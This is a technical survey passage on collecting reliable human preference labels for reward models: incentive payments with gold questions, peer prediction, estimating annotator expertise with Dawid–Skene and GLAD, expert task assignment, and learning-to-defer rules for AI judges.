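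Gold questions for preference data therefore need answers that almost everyone would accept. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, add that these questions should look like ordinary items. They choose the pairs for which an existing reward model's predictions are most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the predictions for the most certain tenth of pairs matched human labels over 90% of the time.

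They then compared these gold questions with explicit attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option, in an experiment with 90 annotators on the research platform Prolific. Annotators who got every check right were more accurate on the remaining items than those who missed at least one. The gap was larger for the gold questions, so they are better at identifying careful annotators. The experiment did not include a skip option.

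Easy gold questions could undermine the incentive to skip. Shah and Zhou's proof assumes that any item could be a gold question. If annotators notice that gold questions always have an obvious answer, they can infer that a difficult item won't affect their pay, so they lose no money by guessing. A platform that wants generalists to skip cardiology items needs cardiology gold questions with answers from a specialist. The warfarin question would be suitable, since one response is dangerous and a cardiologist can identify it. A reward model trained on little cardiology data would be poor at selecting such questions, although Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that human experts could make the final selection.

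Gold questions also lose their value once annotators can recognise them. A NIPS reviewer warned that workers who receive zero payment learn that they got a gold question wrong, and that a group could pool this information to identify the gold questions. Shah and Zhou answered that every incentive-compatible rule leaks such information and that there was little evidence of organised cheating on commercial platforms.

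### How well people judge their own competence

Annotators can follow the threshold rule only if they know how likely they are to be right. According to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), most people overestimate their own abilities, and Gadiraju and colleagues found that online crowd workers show the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which poor performers overestimate themselves, supposedly because recognising a good answer takes the same skill as producing one. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute how to measure and interpret the effect, but that confidence can diverge systematically from performance, especially where people get little independent feedback. Annotators who never learn the right answers get little such feedback.

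*When confidence and competence collide* (2017) reports on an online game in which players guessed a location and stated their confidence. Among players who guessed the wrong continent, confidence was not detectably related to the distance from the true location (correlation −0.006). The relation was significant in all the better-performing groups. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) reports an experiment in which overconfidence decreased as people's ability at the task rose.

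The mechanism is therefore likely to work worst for the annotators whose guesses most need preventing. Suppose a generalist feels 85% sure about cardiology items but is right 55% of the time. With T = 3/4, the generalist answers, expecting each gold question to raise pay by 13% on average, but each one lowers it by 27% on average. The platform saves money, but the bad ratings still enter the dataset, where they can distort the reward model. Shah and Zhou simulated workers with inaccurate confidence and got results similar to their earlier ones, but they made the errors in confidence random and did not simulate workers who were overconfident as a group.

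Some remedies target self-assessment directly. *Knowing About Knowing* cites evidence from Kruger and colleagues that training people in a task largely corrects their overestimates. *Design and Evaluation of Crowd-sourcing Platforms Based on Users Confidence Judgments* (2022) describes a system that gives workers a test, asks them what percentage they got right, and recruits partly on the accuracy of that estimate. The paper also describes a mathematical model, based on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which giving confident workers more weight caused more errors than a simple majority vote. Platforms should therefore check workers' stated confidence against their results before relying on it.

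### Risk, effort and losing everything

Shah and Zhou assume that annotators maximise their average pay. They argue that crowd workers do tens to hundreds of small tasks a day, so good and bad luck soon even out. This argument is weaker for a specialist who rates a few long items for a higher fee.

Annotators who dislike risk will skip too often. Suppose the value of money to an annotator grows with the square root of the amount, so that four times the pay is worth only twice as much. With T = 3/4, this person should answer only when at least 87% sure (√0.75 ≈ 0.87), and the platform loses many ratings it wanted. Shah and Zhou derive an adjusted payment rule for such cases, but to use it the platform has to know how annotators value money.

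Liu, Cai and colleagues assume that annotators are risk-averse, citing studies of human behaviour. People also choose between pay schemes for reasons other than their expected score. In *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025), which repeated and adapted an earlier experiment, subjects predicted their test scores and voted on how they would be paid. Most votes matched the subjects' predictions, but a notable share did not.

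Double or nothing also does not account for the effort of reading an item. Suppose a batch of 60 items contains three gold questions, with T = 3/4 and a maximum payment of $1. An annotator who would be 80% sure after careful reading gains at most a third of a cent on average by answering one more item instead of skipping it. Skipping the whole batch earns 42 cents, while answering all 60 items with 90% confidence in each earns an average of 73 cents, or 31 cents more.

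Using ten gold questions would cut the pay for skipping everything to 6 cents. But the annotator with 90% confidence would then average 35 cents and have a 65% chance of earning nothing. Mistakes in the platform's answers would make this worse, because a careful annotator could lose everything for a correct rating.

A platform can soften the rule by paying a fixed wage and applying double or nothing only to a bonus. The wage doesn't change the threshold for annotators who maximise average pay, because it adds the same amount to every outcome. Shah and Zhou paid workers this way in their experiments and received only positive comments, though the workers were risking just a few cents.

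Double or nothing may also be unfair. A skip leaves the bonus unchanged, but an annotator who happens to receive many items outside their field will still earn less than a colleague who gets familiar ones.

A developer who wants to reward care in general can use less drastic bonuses. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares a bonus for passing a quality threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. In its model, checking four times as many items cuts the developer's loss from imperfect monitoring to about a quarter with proportional pay, but only to slightly less than half with the threshold bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues explain that thresholds are weaker because more precise checks let annotators reduce their effort until they only just pass. Neither paper's model lets annotators skip items.

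### Payment without gold questions

*How Humans Help LLMs* calculates that reliable expert checks would require inspecting 100 to 500 ratings per annotator on three of its four datasets. It argues that a company that can afford this could hire the experts to do the annotation. It proposes giving annotators some items twice and paying a bonus based on how often their two ratings agree. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but annotators who are consistently wrong would still earn the full bonus.

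Peer prediction instead bases pay on how an annotator's ratings relate to other people's. The simplest form, output agreement, pays two annotators when they give the same rating. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) that this encourages people to report whatever they expect the majority to say. A cardiologist who expects generalists to prefer the longer answer would earn more by choosing it too.

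Correlated agreement gives an annotator a point for agreeing with a peer on an item and subtracts a point if the same rating matches the peer's rating of a different item. Someone who always picks the first response will match equally often in both cases and earn nothing on average. But if response order is random and two annotators always pick the longer response, they will agree on every item and match only half the time across items, so they earn points for a shared shortcut as they would for knowledge.

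Zhang and colleagues also show that these rules can fail when pay is not proportional to the score, as with a bonus for passing a threshold. For two-way choices, they propose enforced agreement, which sets how often each answer should appear. If an annotator gives one answer too often, the platform randomly flips the excess before comparing ratings. Annotators do best by reporting honestly under any payment that rises with the score, provided that other annotators are honest and their ratings are positively correlated.

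Most peer prediction across several tasks assumes that the tasks are statistically alike, but comparisons of different pairs are not. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents a payment rule for comparisons that uses three responses, A, B and C, and three annotators. Suppose the first annotator prefers A to B. This suggests that A is strong and B is weak, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The platform therefore rewards the first annotator if the second prefers C to B, and deducts the same amount if the third prefers C to A. If the first annotator prefers B to A, the platform gives the reward if the second prefers B to C, and makes the deduction if the third prefers A to C.

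For example, suppose A has a reward of 1.10, C has 0.55 and B has 0 under the Bradley–Terry model. If each match that earns a reward scores +1 and each mismatch −1, with the signs reversed for the comparison that carries a penalty, reporting A earns 0.54 on average, reporting B loses 0.54, and choosing at random earns zero. Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting is each annotator's best policy if the others are honest, and that it pays at least as well as any other strategy all annotators might share. Their proof covers the Bradley–Terry model and other models in which preferences are consistent across responses. They also tested the rule on existing data about sushi preferences and music listening. Honest reports had the stronger incentive there, even though the data did not fit the assumptions perfectly.

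Recent work has begun to connect these rules with language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents peer prediction as a way to get honest ratings for RLHF when nobody can observe the truth directly. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to evaluating and training language models, not to paying human annotators. It describes the usual assumption that all participants have the same prior beliefs as the biggest practical barrier, and proves that a large and diverse pool can make up for differences in those beliefs.

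Chen and colleagues' rule has no skip option. A random guesser earns nothing on average, so a small fixed fee for skipping might persuade annotators who know they are guessing to skip instead, but the proof doesn't cover that change. The rule also requires peers who understand the subject, since it would penalise a cardiologist for correctly disagreeing with generalists who share a bias. Comparing cardiologists only with each other would avoid this, but that requires at least three, and the pool of 100 annotators described earlier has only two.

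## Measuring expertise and assigning items to annotators

To send the warfarin question to someone who can judge it, a platform has to know which annotators can. Expertise here means the probability that an annotator picks the better response on items in a given subject. With two responses, guessing gives 50%. The same person may score 90% on cardiology and 55% on tax law.

Platforms often rely on substitutes for this number. A degree is easy to check, and Wang and colleagues required one for science items. But a cardiologist who specialises in heart rhythm may be out of date on mechanical valves. Diligence is no more reliable, since an annotator can read every word of both answers about warfarin and still not know which is dangerous. Agreement with other annotators is easy to compute, but it measures accuracy only if the others are mostly right.

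### Testing annotators with gold questions

The most direct way to measure expertise is to test annotators. Ho, Jabbari and Vaughan (2013), in *Adaptive Task Assignment for Crowdsourced Classification*, divide tasks into types and assume that each worker has one level of accuracy per type. They estimate this accuracy as the share of gold questions of that type that the worker answers correctly. Asking ln(2/δ)/(2t²) gold questions per type is enough to get within t of the true accuracy with probability 1 − δ.

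For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula gives 185 questions per annotator per subject. This bound is cautious, but the usual normal approximation still gives about 80 for an annotator whose accuracy is near 70%. With 20 questions, the margin for the same annotator is about 20 points. A test that short can usually distinguish a cardiologist who is right 90% of the time from someone who is guessing, but not from a generalist who is right 75% of the time.

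Someone also has to supply the correct answers. Ho and colleagues suggest that a platform without gold questions can create them by giving a small set of tasks to many workers. This is risky for cardiology, because many generalists may agree on the wrong answer.

### Dawid–Skene: estimating errors without an answer key

Doctors who assess the same patient often disagree, and nobody may know who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in this situation. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each answer when each answer is the true one. For an item whose true answer is k, it assumes that annotators err independently of one another:

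P(true answer is k, given the ratings) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, rating 1) × θ₂(k, rating 2) × …

Here π(k) is the share of items whose true answer is k, and θⱼ(k, rating j) is the entry in annotator j's matrix for that answer and rating.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) finds these numbers by alternating between two steps. The M-step estimates the matrices from the current probabilities of each possible true answer, and the E-step updates those probabilities using the matrices.

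Suppose Nora, a cardiologist, and two generalists, Omar and Paul, rate ten pairs of medical answers. The ratings below record whether the annotator preferred the longer response (L) or the shorter one (S), because "Response A" means something different on each item.

| Number of items | Nora | Omar | Paul | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | L | L | L | L |
| 2 | S | S | S | S |
| 2 | S | S | L | S |
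| 2 | S | L | S | S |
| 1 | S | L | L | L |

EM can start by treating the majority verdicts as the truth, which makes L correct on four items and S correct on six. Measured against these verdicts in the M-step, Nora chooses L on three of the four L items (75%) and S on all six S items. Omar and Paul each choose L on all four L items and on two of the six S items (33%).

The E-step applies these rates to the last row of the table, where Nora disagrees with the other two:

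- Longer response better: 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.100
- Shorter response better: 0.6 × 1 × 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.067

The probability that the longer response is better falls from 100% to 60% (0.100/0.167). It drops to 40% after another round and approaches zero with further rounds. An L from Omar or Paul is weak evidence because both often choose L when S is right. EM ends up favoring the shorter response on this item, against the majority vote. In its final estimates, Nora is correct on all ten items, and the generalists wrongly choose the longer response on three of the seven S items.

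Nora's perfect score rests on only ten items, three of them L items. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, warn that EM often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Their software starts from a weak prior assumption, equivalent to about eight ratings at 60% accuracy. If the true answers were known, Nora's three correct L items would give an estimated accuracy of 71% (7.8/11) on L items instead of 100%.

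The model also ignores abstentions. According to the documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, only the observed ratings enter the formula when some are missing. If Omar skipped every cardiology item because he knew his limits, his skips would add no information to the Dawid–Skene estimates.

### Difficult items and several skills

An annotator who receives only hard items will make more mistakes than an equally good one who receives easy items. Routing creates this problem deliberately, since specialists get the hard cases. GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties, separates the two influences. As Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar (2018), in *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability*, describe it, the formula is:

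P(correct) = σ(αβ)

The annotator's ability is α, which is zero for someone who guesses and negative for someone who is usually wrong. The item's difficulty is 1/β. An annotator with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β = 1, but 62% of the time on a harder item with β = 0.25. EM estimates each annotator's α and each item's β from the annotators' answers.

Zhao and colleagues used these estimates to assign work, repeatedly sending the most uncertain task to the worker with the highest estimated ability who had not yet labelled it. They simulated eight good and 16 bad workers. All were perfect on easy tasks, but on hard ones the good workers were 95% accurate and the bad workers 54%. The method reached almost 100% accuracy on 750 tasks with about 3,300 labels. When workers were chosen at random and tasks were taken in order, it took about 5,500 labels to come close to that accuracy. When tasks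 were also chosen at random, the same number of labels gave only 94%. The researchers acknowledge that always choosing the worker who seems best is risky, because the estimate may be wrong and the platform would then never test the others.

GLAD gives each annotator one ability number, so an annotator who is better than a colleague on one item must be better on every item. It can't describe a cardiologist and a programmer who are each better in their own field. A multi-skill model gives each annotator an ability per subject and each item a weight per subject, multiplies them subject by subject, and converts the sum to a probability with the logistic function. If a cardiologist has abilities of 2 in medicine and 0 in programming, and the warfarin question has weights of 1 and 0, the cardiologist has an 88% chance of being right. A programmer with the reverse abilities has a 50% chance.

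If ability is estimated separately for each annotator in each subject, a hundred annotators and ten subjects require 1,000 estimates, many of them based on a handful of ratings. Pullin and colleagues describe a hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene that handles sparse data by sharing information between annotators. This makes the estimates more stable, but it also pulls a rare specialist's estimate towards the pool's average until the specialist has rated enough items.

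Even the simpler models need several ratings per item to be worth using. Ueda and colleagues compared them with majority voting on a dataset in which workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. With five labels per item, majority voting was right on 84.5% of items, Dawid–Skene on 89.9% and GLAD on 89.4%. With two labels, Dawid–Skene scored 75.7%, slightly below majority voting at 76.9%.

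### How many generalists match one expert

A platform could pay several cheaper annotators instead of one specialist and take a majority vote. If each generalist is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, three of them produce a correct majority with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%. Larger groups do better:

| Generalists at 70% | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
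| 3 | 78.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% |
| 7 | 87.4% |
| 9 | 90.1% |

It takes nine generalists to match one specialist who is right 90% of the time, so hiring the specialist is cheaper if the fee is less than nine times a generalist's. The ratio depends on the accuracy the platform wants. Three specialists have a 97.2% chance of a correct majority, and matching them takes 21 generalists, or seven for each specialist.

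The number of generalists needed depends heavily on their accuracy. At 55% accuracy, it takes around 160 of them to reach 90%, and at 50% no number is enough.

Shared errors change the result even when individual accuracy stays the same. Suppose that on 20% of items, a fluent but wrong answer misleads every generalist. On the other 80%, each is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each generalist still has an overall accuracy of 70% (0.8 × 0.875), but a majority vote of three is now correct on only 76.6% of items, and a vote of nine on 79.8%. Adding more generalists can't raise this above 80%, because they are all wrong on the misleading items, so one specialist with 90% accuracy outperforms any number of them.

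Specialists can also share errors, for example if they all trained under the same outdated guideline. A second cardiologist therefore adds less information than a calculation assuming independent errors suggests, though still more than another generalist who makes the same mistake as the first.

### Spending a fixed budget at random

The calculation above assumes that the platform knows who is accurate. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) studies a platform that doesn't. The platform has many questions with two possible answers and pays the same amount for every answer. Workers take one batch each and may never return, and each worker's accuracy is the same on every question. The goal is to keep the error rate below ε with as few answers as possible.

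Their method assigns the work at random and then estimates reliability from the answers:

1. Choose how many workers will answer each question and how many questions each worker will get, and match them at random.
2. Give every worker a trust score close to 1.
3. For each question, add up the answers, coded as +1 and −1, weighted by the workers' trust scores.
4. Raise a worker's trust score for each answer that matches the weighted verdict, and lower it for each mismatch.
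5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then take the final weighted votes as the answers.

When the method updates the link between a worker and a question, it leaves out that worker's own answer to the question, so workers can't gain trust by agreeing with themselves.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the crowd, q, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over workers with accuracy p. The squared term is 0 for a worker who guesses at random, 0.16 at 70% accuracy and 0.64 at 90%. The number of answers needed per question grows in proportion to (1/q) × ln(1/ε), but for majority voting the factor 1/q can become 1/q². If q halves, this method needs twice as many answers, and majority voting can need four times as many.

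The guarantee proved by Karger and colleagues describes how the number of answers needed grows, but it does not estimate the actual number well. For a crowd with 70% accuracy and a target error rate of 10%, their formula gives about 600 answers per question as sufficient, although a simple majority vote of nine would be enough. In a Mechanical Turk experiment in which 28 workers compared colours, their method began to beat majority voting at around eight answers per question.

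In the hypothetical pool with two cardiologists among 100 annotators, suppose the cardiologists are right 90% of the time on cardiology items and everyone else guesses. Then q is 0.0128, compared with 0.64 for the cardiologists alone, so random assignment needs about 50 times as many answers. The method beats majority voting only if (answers per question − 1) × (questions per worker − 1) × q² exceeds 1. With three answers per question, each annotator would have to rate over 3,000 cardiology items before the trust scores became useful.

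Karger and colleagues also prove that choosing assignments in response to earlier answers can't reduce how fast the cost grows for the least favourable mix of workers. They attribute this to workers who come and go, and conclude that a platform needs a reputation system to benefit from adaptive assignment. The companies that train language models often employ the same contractors for months, so this result applies to them much less. Even when workers change, it may not always hold. According to a NIPS review, *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) presents an adaptive scheme that in some cases outperforms the best fixed assignment by more than any constant factor.

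### Reserving experts for the items that need them

A platform can learn what each returning annotator does well. But giving each arriving annotator the item type on which that person scores highest can use experts on items that others could rate nearly as well. Suppose a cardiologist scores 95% on general items and 90% on cardiology, a generalist scores 90% and 50%, and the platform has one item of each type. If the cardiologist arrives first and takes the general item, the expected number of correct ratings is 0.95 + 0.50 = 1.45. Reversing the assignment gives 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80.

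In *Online Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing Markets*, Ho and Vaughan (2012) solve this problem by giving each type of task a shadow price. The requester wants each type done a set number of times and must assign every worker on arrival, without knowing who will come next. The same workers return many times, and the requester sees the quality of each piece of work immediately.

Their algorithm, the Dual Task Assigner, uses an initial share of arrivals to try each worker on the different task types and records the average quality for each type. It then solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to set a penalty for each type based on the workers' measured skills and the number of tasks to be done. After that, each worker gets the available type with the highest estimated skill minus penalty. In the example, a penalty of 0.20 on general items and zero on cardiology sends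 the cardiologist to cardiology (0.90 against 0.75) and the generalist to the general item (0.70 against 0.50).

Ho and Vaughan prove that if workers arrive in random order, total quality is likely to be at least (1 − γ)(1 − 2ε) times the best possible, where γ is the share of arrivals used for learning and ε is a bound on the average error in the skill estimates. That error shrinks as the number of arrivals grows relative to the number of worker-task combinations. A specialist who rarely appears can still weaken this guarantee, because the platform has no time to learn that person's skill.

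The researchers tested the Dual Task Assigner on 8,000 sets of tasks completed by 612 Mechanical Turk workers, who sorted images of ellipses. Each set contained all eight versions of the task, so the researchers could replay the data under different assignment rules. When the tasks ranged from easy to hard, rules that ignored prices used up the easy tasks and then had to give hard ones to workers who could not do them. The Dual Task Assigner did better than both these rules and random assignment. Its advantage was small when workers were skilled at different types of task, because giving each worker their best task was then usually the best assignment overall.

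Bandit algorithms balance trying out options against using the best one so far. *Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing Markets* (2013) notes that they are easiest to apply when the quality of each task is immediately observable. Preference data doesn't meet this condition, because a developer who could immediately tell whether a rating was right would not need the rating.

Ho, Jabbari and Vaughan remove this requirement by testing workers on gold questions. In their version, workers arrive once and state how many tasks they will do. The platform wants every answer to have an error rate below ε while buying as few labels as possible. The steps are:

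1. Hire some extra workers and test them on gold questions of every type.
2. Use their results to calculate a weight x for each task, which is higher where suitable workers are scarce.
3. Test each new worker in the same way, and calculate (2p − 1)² for each type from the measured accuracy p.
4. Give the worker the tasks with the highest values of x(2p − 1)² − 1, up to the worker's limit, leaving out any with a negative value.
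5. Combine the answers by a vote in which each worker has a weight of 2p − 1.

The −1 in step 4 is the price of a label. For a cardiology task with a weight of 3, a cardiologist with 90% accuracy has a value of 0.92 and is assigned the task. A generalist with 70% accuracy has a value of −0.52 and is not assigned it, even if no one else is available.

For each task, the platform buys labels until their values of (2p − 1)² add up to at least 2 ln(1/ε), which guarantees the target error rate ε when the accuracies are known. For an error rate of 10%, the required total is 4.6, which takes eight labels from specialists who are 90% accurate. One such specialist would already meet the target, so the rule buys seven more labels than necessary in this case. The full guarantee is that, with high probability, the number of labels stays within a stated factor of the minimum this rule allows, and that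 the error rate approaches ε as the number of gold questions increases.

Ho and colleagues tested the algorithm only in simulations, with 1,000 tasks and 300 workers. When each worker was 70% accurate on one type of task and guessed on the rest, accuracy fell quickly under random assignment as the number of types rose from one to three, and much more slowly under their algorithm. When all workers were equally good, their algorithm did relatively poorly because it still used labels on the tests. With three types, ten gold questions per type and 90 extra workers, the tests alone can use 11,700 labels. A platform that keeps its annotators can use the test results for months of work.

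A platform can also test workers less by learning about them from their ordinary answers. *Task Selection for Bandit-Based Task Assignment in Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (2015) examines a bandit method that allows a worker's reliability to vary with the task. The paper reports that choosing the tasks whose answers were least certain significantly improved performance.

### When the majority is wrong

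Like double-or-nothing pay, most of these methods assume that each item has a correct answer, which many preference items lack. Karger and colleagues suggest defining the "truth" as whatever most of the crowd would say. That definition suits questions about taste, but it counts a cardiologist as wrong whenever most generalists disagree.

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, adapt the idea of annotator reliability to preferences. In their model, an annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula with probability w and tosses a coin otherwise:

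P(A preferred to B) = w × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − w) × ½

An EM algorithm estimates the rewards and each annotator's w together. The model can therefore attribute random labels to the annotator, whereas an ordinary reward model treats them as evidence of a weaker preference.

The estimate of w rises when an annotator's choices match the model's current ranking, which comes from all the annotators. Aczel and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 and 0.72 between w and agreement with the final ranking in two sets of annotators. They present this as evidence that the model identifies reliable people, but the calculation of w makes some correlation almost inevitable, even if the majority is wrong.

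The ratings by Nora, Omar and Paul illustrate how this can happen. In the earlier table, Omar and Paul each wrongly chose the longer response on three of seven items, and their mistakes coincided on one. Suppose they make the same number of mistakes, but on the same three items:

| Number of items | Nora | Omar | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | L | L | L |
| 4 | S | S | S |
| 3 | S | L | L |

The majority verdict is now L on six items. Starting from these verdicts, Dawid–Skene gives Omar and Paul perfect scores and estimates that Nora misses half of the L items. The next E-step changes nothing, because two apparently perfect annotators outweigh her. Starting from Nora's answers would instead give her the perfect score, but the ratings would fit the model far less well, because it assumes that annotators err independently and so would rarely make the same three mistakes. A platform that used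 these scores to pay people or assign items would send Nora fewer cardiology items.

Gold answers help only if enough of them cover items on which annotators disagree. If a second cardiologist confirms that S is right on one of the three disputed items, EM still converges to an 83% probability that L is right on the other two. If the cardiologist confirms two, EM rejects the generalists' answer on the third. Gold answers on the seven undisputed items would make no difference, since everyone already agrees on them.

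These results suggest choosing gold questions from items on which specialists and generalists disagree, and estimating reliability separately for each subject. Preference data has two other limitations. Aczel and colleagues used their model to rank a small number of systems, each compared many times, whereas most pairs in a reward-model dataset have only a few ratings. Even a skilled annotator also gets a low w if their taste is unusual.

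### Measured gaps between experts and non-experts

GPQA, a benchmark published in 2024, was an early measure of how much expertise matters on very hard material. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions that they later recognised as flawed. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing, after spending more than 30 minutes per question on average with unrestricted web access.

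These figures can be roughly converted to accuracies for choosing between two responses. If people either know the answer or guess at random, non-experts knew 12% of the answers and experts 53%. With only two options, the same knowledge would give accuracies of 56% and 77%, and it would take about 37 independent non-experts to match one expert.

This estimate probably overstates the gap for ordinary specialist items, because GPQA's questions were written to be hard for non-experts even when they search the web. The best-known subset, GPQA Diamond, is even less suitable for measuring the gap, because its 198 questions were selected as ones that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong, which guarantees a large gap. Comparing two written responses is also a different task from answering a question. An annotator may learn enough from the explanation in a good response to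 recognise that it is good, or may be persuaded by the explanation in a bad one.

Aczel and colleagues provide newer evidence on selecting annotators, although they screened for eyesight and display quality instead of specialist knowledge. Annotators compared images produced by 28 compression systems. The researchers then resampled the annotators 10,000 times and checked how often each method identified the best system:

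| Method | Unscreened annotators | Screened annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 23.6% | 98.9% |
| Bradley–Terry with a reliability term for each annotator | 61.4% | 99.9% |

Modelling reliability helped a lot with unscreened annotators, but screening helped more. The difference between screened and unscreened annotators was smaller for the ranking as a whole, which correlated with the reference ranking at about 0.84 for unscreened annotators and 0.92 for screened ones. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the study.

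### Users as annotators

The person who asked a question may be better able to judge the answers than a contractor who knows nothing about the subject. OpenAI's ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer. But users have little reason to choose carefully, and because users write their own prompts, the platform can't check their choices with gold questions or repeated items.

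Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other. A careful user should choose the stronger model's response more often, while a careless one will choose each about equally. Their formula for user j is:

P(j chooses the stronger model) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

The parameter μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (choosing at random) to 1 (full attention). If μ is 74%, a fully attentive user should choose the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and one choosing at random about 25 times.

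An EM algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness, η, from their choices and a current guess about how attentiveness varies across users, then updates the guess and repeats. The developer keeps the data from users with high estimates. The choices alone can't separate η from μ, because a fully attentive user (η = 1) with μ = 60% and a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 100% would both choose the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li therefore suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ. If μ is the same for everyone, an error in the estimate doesn't change the ranking of users who have made the same number of choices.

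The researchers tested the method with 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. They used a reward model's choices to simulate attentive users and random choices to simulate carelessness. They then trained a language model either on all the data or only on data from the 80% of users with the highest estimates, and measured how often its responses beat those of the original model. In four comparisons, filtering raised this win rate by one to six percentage points.

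Filtering can identify careless users only if the gap between the two models is large enough. When the same model wrote both responses, filtering left the win rate at 59%, although removing users by their true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%. With μ at 74% or 98%, filtering raised the win rate to 64%. Cai and Li warn that very large gaps can make the data less useful for training, because the rejected responses are too weak.

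The method measures attention, which is only part of expertise. A patient may ask about warfarin because they don't know the answer, and could read both responses carefully and still choose the dangerous one. The simulation leaves out such users because its attentive users always follow the reward model.

Specialists may also look careless when their questions are hard. Suppose a cardiologist asks questions so difficult that the stronger model gives the better answer only 55% of the time. If the platform assumes that μ is 74%, a cardiologist who always picks the better answer will have an estimated attentiveness of about 0.21, and the filter will probably remove them. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when μ differs between them. The platform would then need a separate estimate of μ for cardiology, from someone able to judge the answers.

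## Learning to defer: when a model decides who labels an item

An AI model can also rate items, and usually costs much less than a person. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models compared responses using nearly the same guideline as the human annotators, with up to eight labelled comparisons as examples. A developer who uses such a model, known as an AI judge, has to decide which items it rates and which go to people. Learning to defer means training a model to make that choice for each item.

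### From the reject option to the deferral rule

The oldest approach, which C. K. Chow studied in 1970, lets a classifier decline to answer but doesn't account for the person who would label the item instead. This is now called the reject option. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining, and the classifier's best answer has probability p of being right. The average penalty for answering is then 1 − p, so the classifier should decline when p is below 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it answers only when it is at least 80% confident.

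A constant cost makes sense if declined items all meet the same fate. But if a person takes them over, the cost depends on how likely that person is to get each one wrong. The comparison becomes:

defer if 1 − p(x) > e(x) + c

Here p(x) is the probability that the model's best answer to item x is right, e(x) is the probability that the person gets it wrong, and c is the penalty for using the person's time, measured in errors. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that when c = 0, this rule gives the lowest error rate that the model and the person can achieve together.

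The two rules differ most when the model's least certain items are also the person's worst. Suppose an AI judge has 100 items, and generalist annotators have time for 20 of them:

| Kind of item | Number | Judge's accuracy | Generalists' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 60 | 90% | 92% |
| Jokes | 20 | 75% | 90% |
| Cardiology | 20 | 60% | 55% |

The judge alone would get 81 items right on average. Sending the generalists the items it is least certain about, which are the cardiology items, lowers the total to 80. The deferral rule sends them the jokes instead and raises the total to 84. If a cardiologist with 90% accuracy joins the pool, deferring a cardiology item becomes worthwhile whenever the penalty for deferring is below 0.30 errors.

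### The deferral loss and its surrogate

The most direct way to apply the rule is to train one model to answer and another to predict whether the person will be right, then compare the two models' confidence. Mozannar and Sontag instead train a single model to do both. They aim to minimize the deferral loss, which is 1 if whoever handles the item gets it wrong and 0 otherwise.

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters in whichever direction lowers the loss. The deferral loss jumps between 0 and 1, so a tiny adjustment usually leaves it unchanged and doesn't reveal which direction would lower it. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate, a smooth loss chosen so that minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the deferral loss.

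Mozannar and Sontag obtained one by treating "defer" as an extra answer. For a comparison of responses A and B, the model outputs three probabilities that add up to 1, and the surrogate is:

loss = −ln q(correct answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × ln q(defer)

Consider many similar items on which A is correct with probability p and the person is right with probability a. Each item adds one unit of weight to the correct answer, and a further unit to "defer" whenever the person is right, for an average total of 1 + a. The loss is lowest when the outputs match each option's share of that weight:

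q(A) = p/(1 + a), q(B) = (1 − p)/(1 + a), q(defer) = a/(1 + a)

"Defer" has the largest share exactly when a is greater than both p and 1 − p, which is the deferral rule when the person's time is ignored. With p = 60% and a cardiologist who is right 90% of the time, the outputs are 32%, 21% and 47%, so the model defers. With a generalist who is right 55% of the time, the outputs are 39%, 26% and 35%, so the model picks A. The surrogate is therefore consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising it produces the best possible rule.

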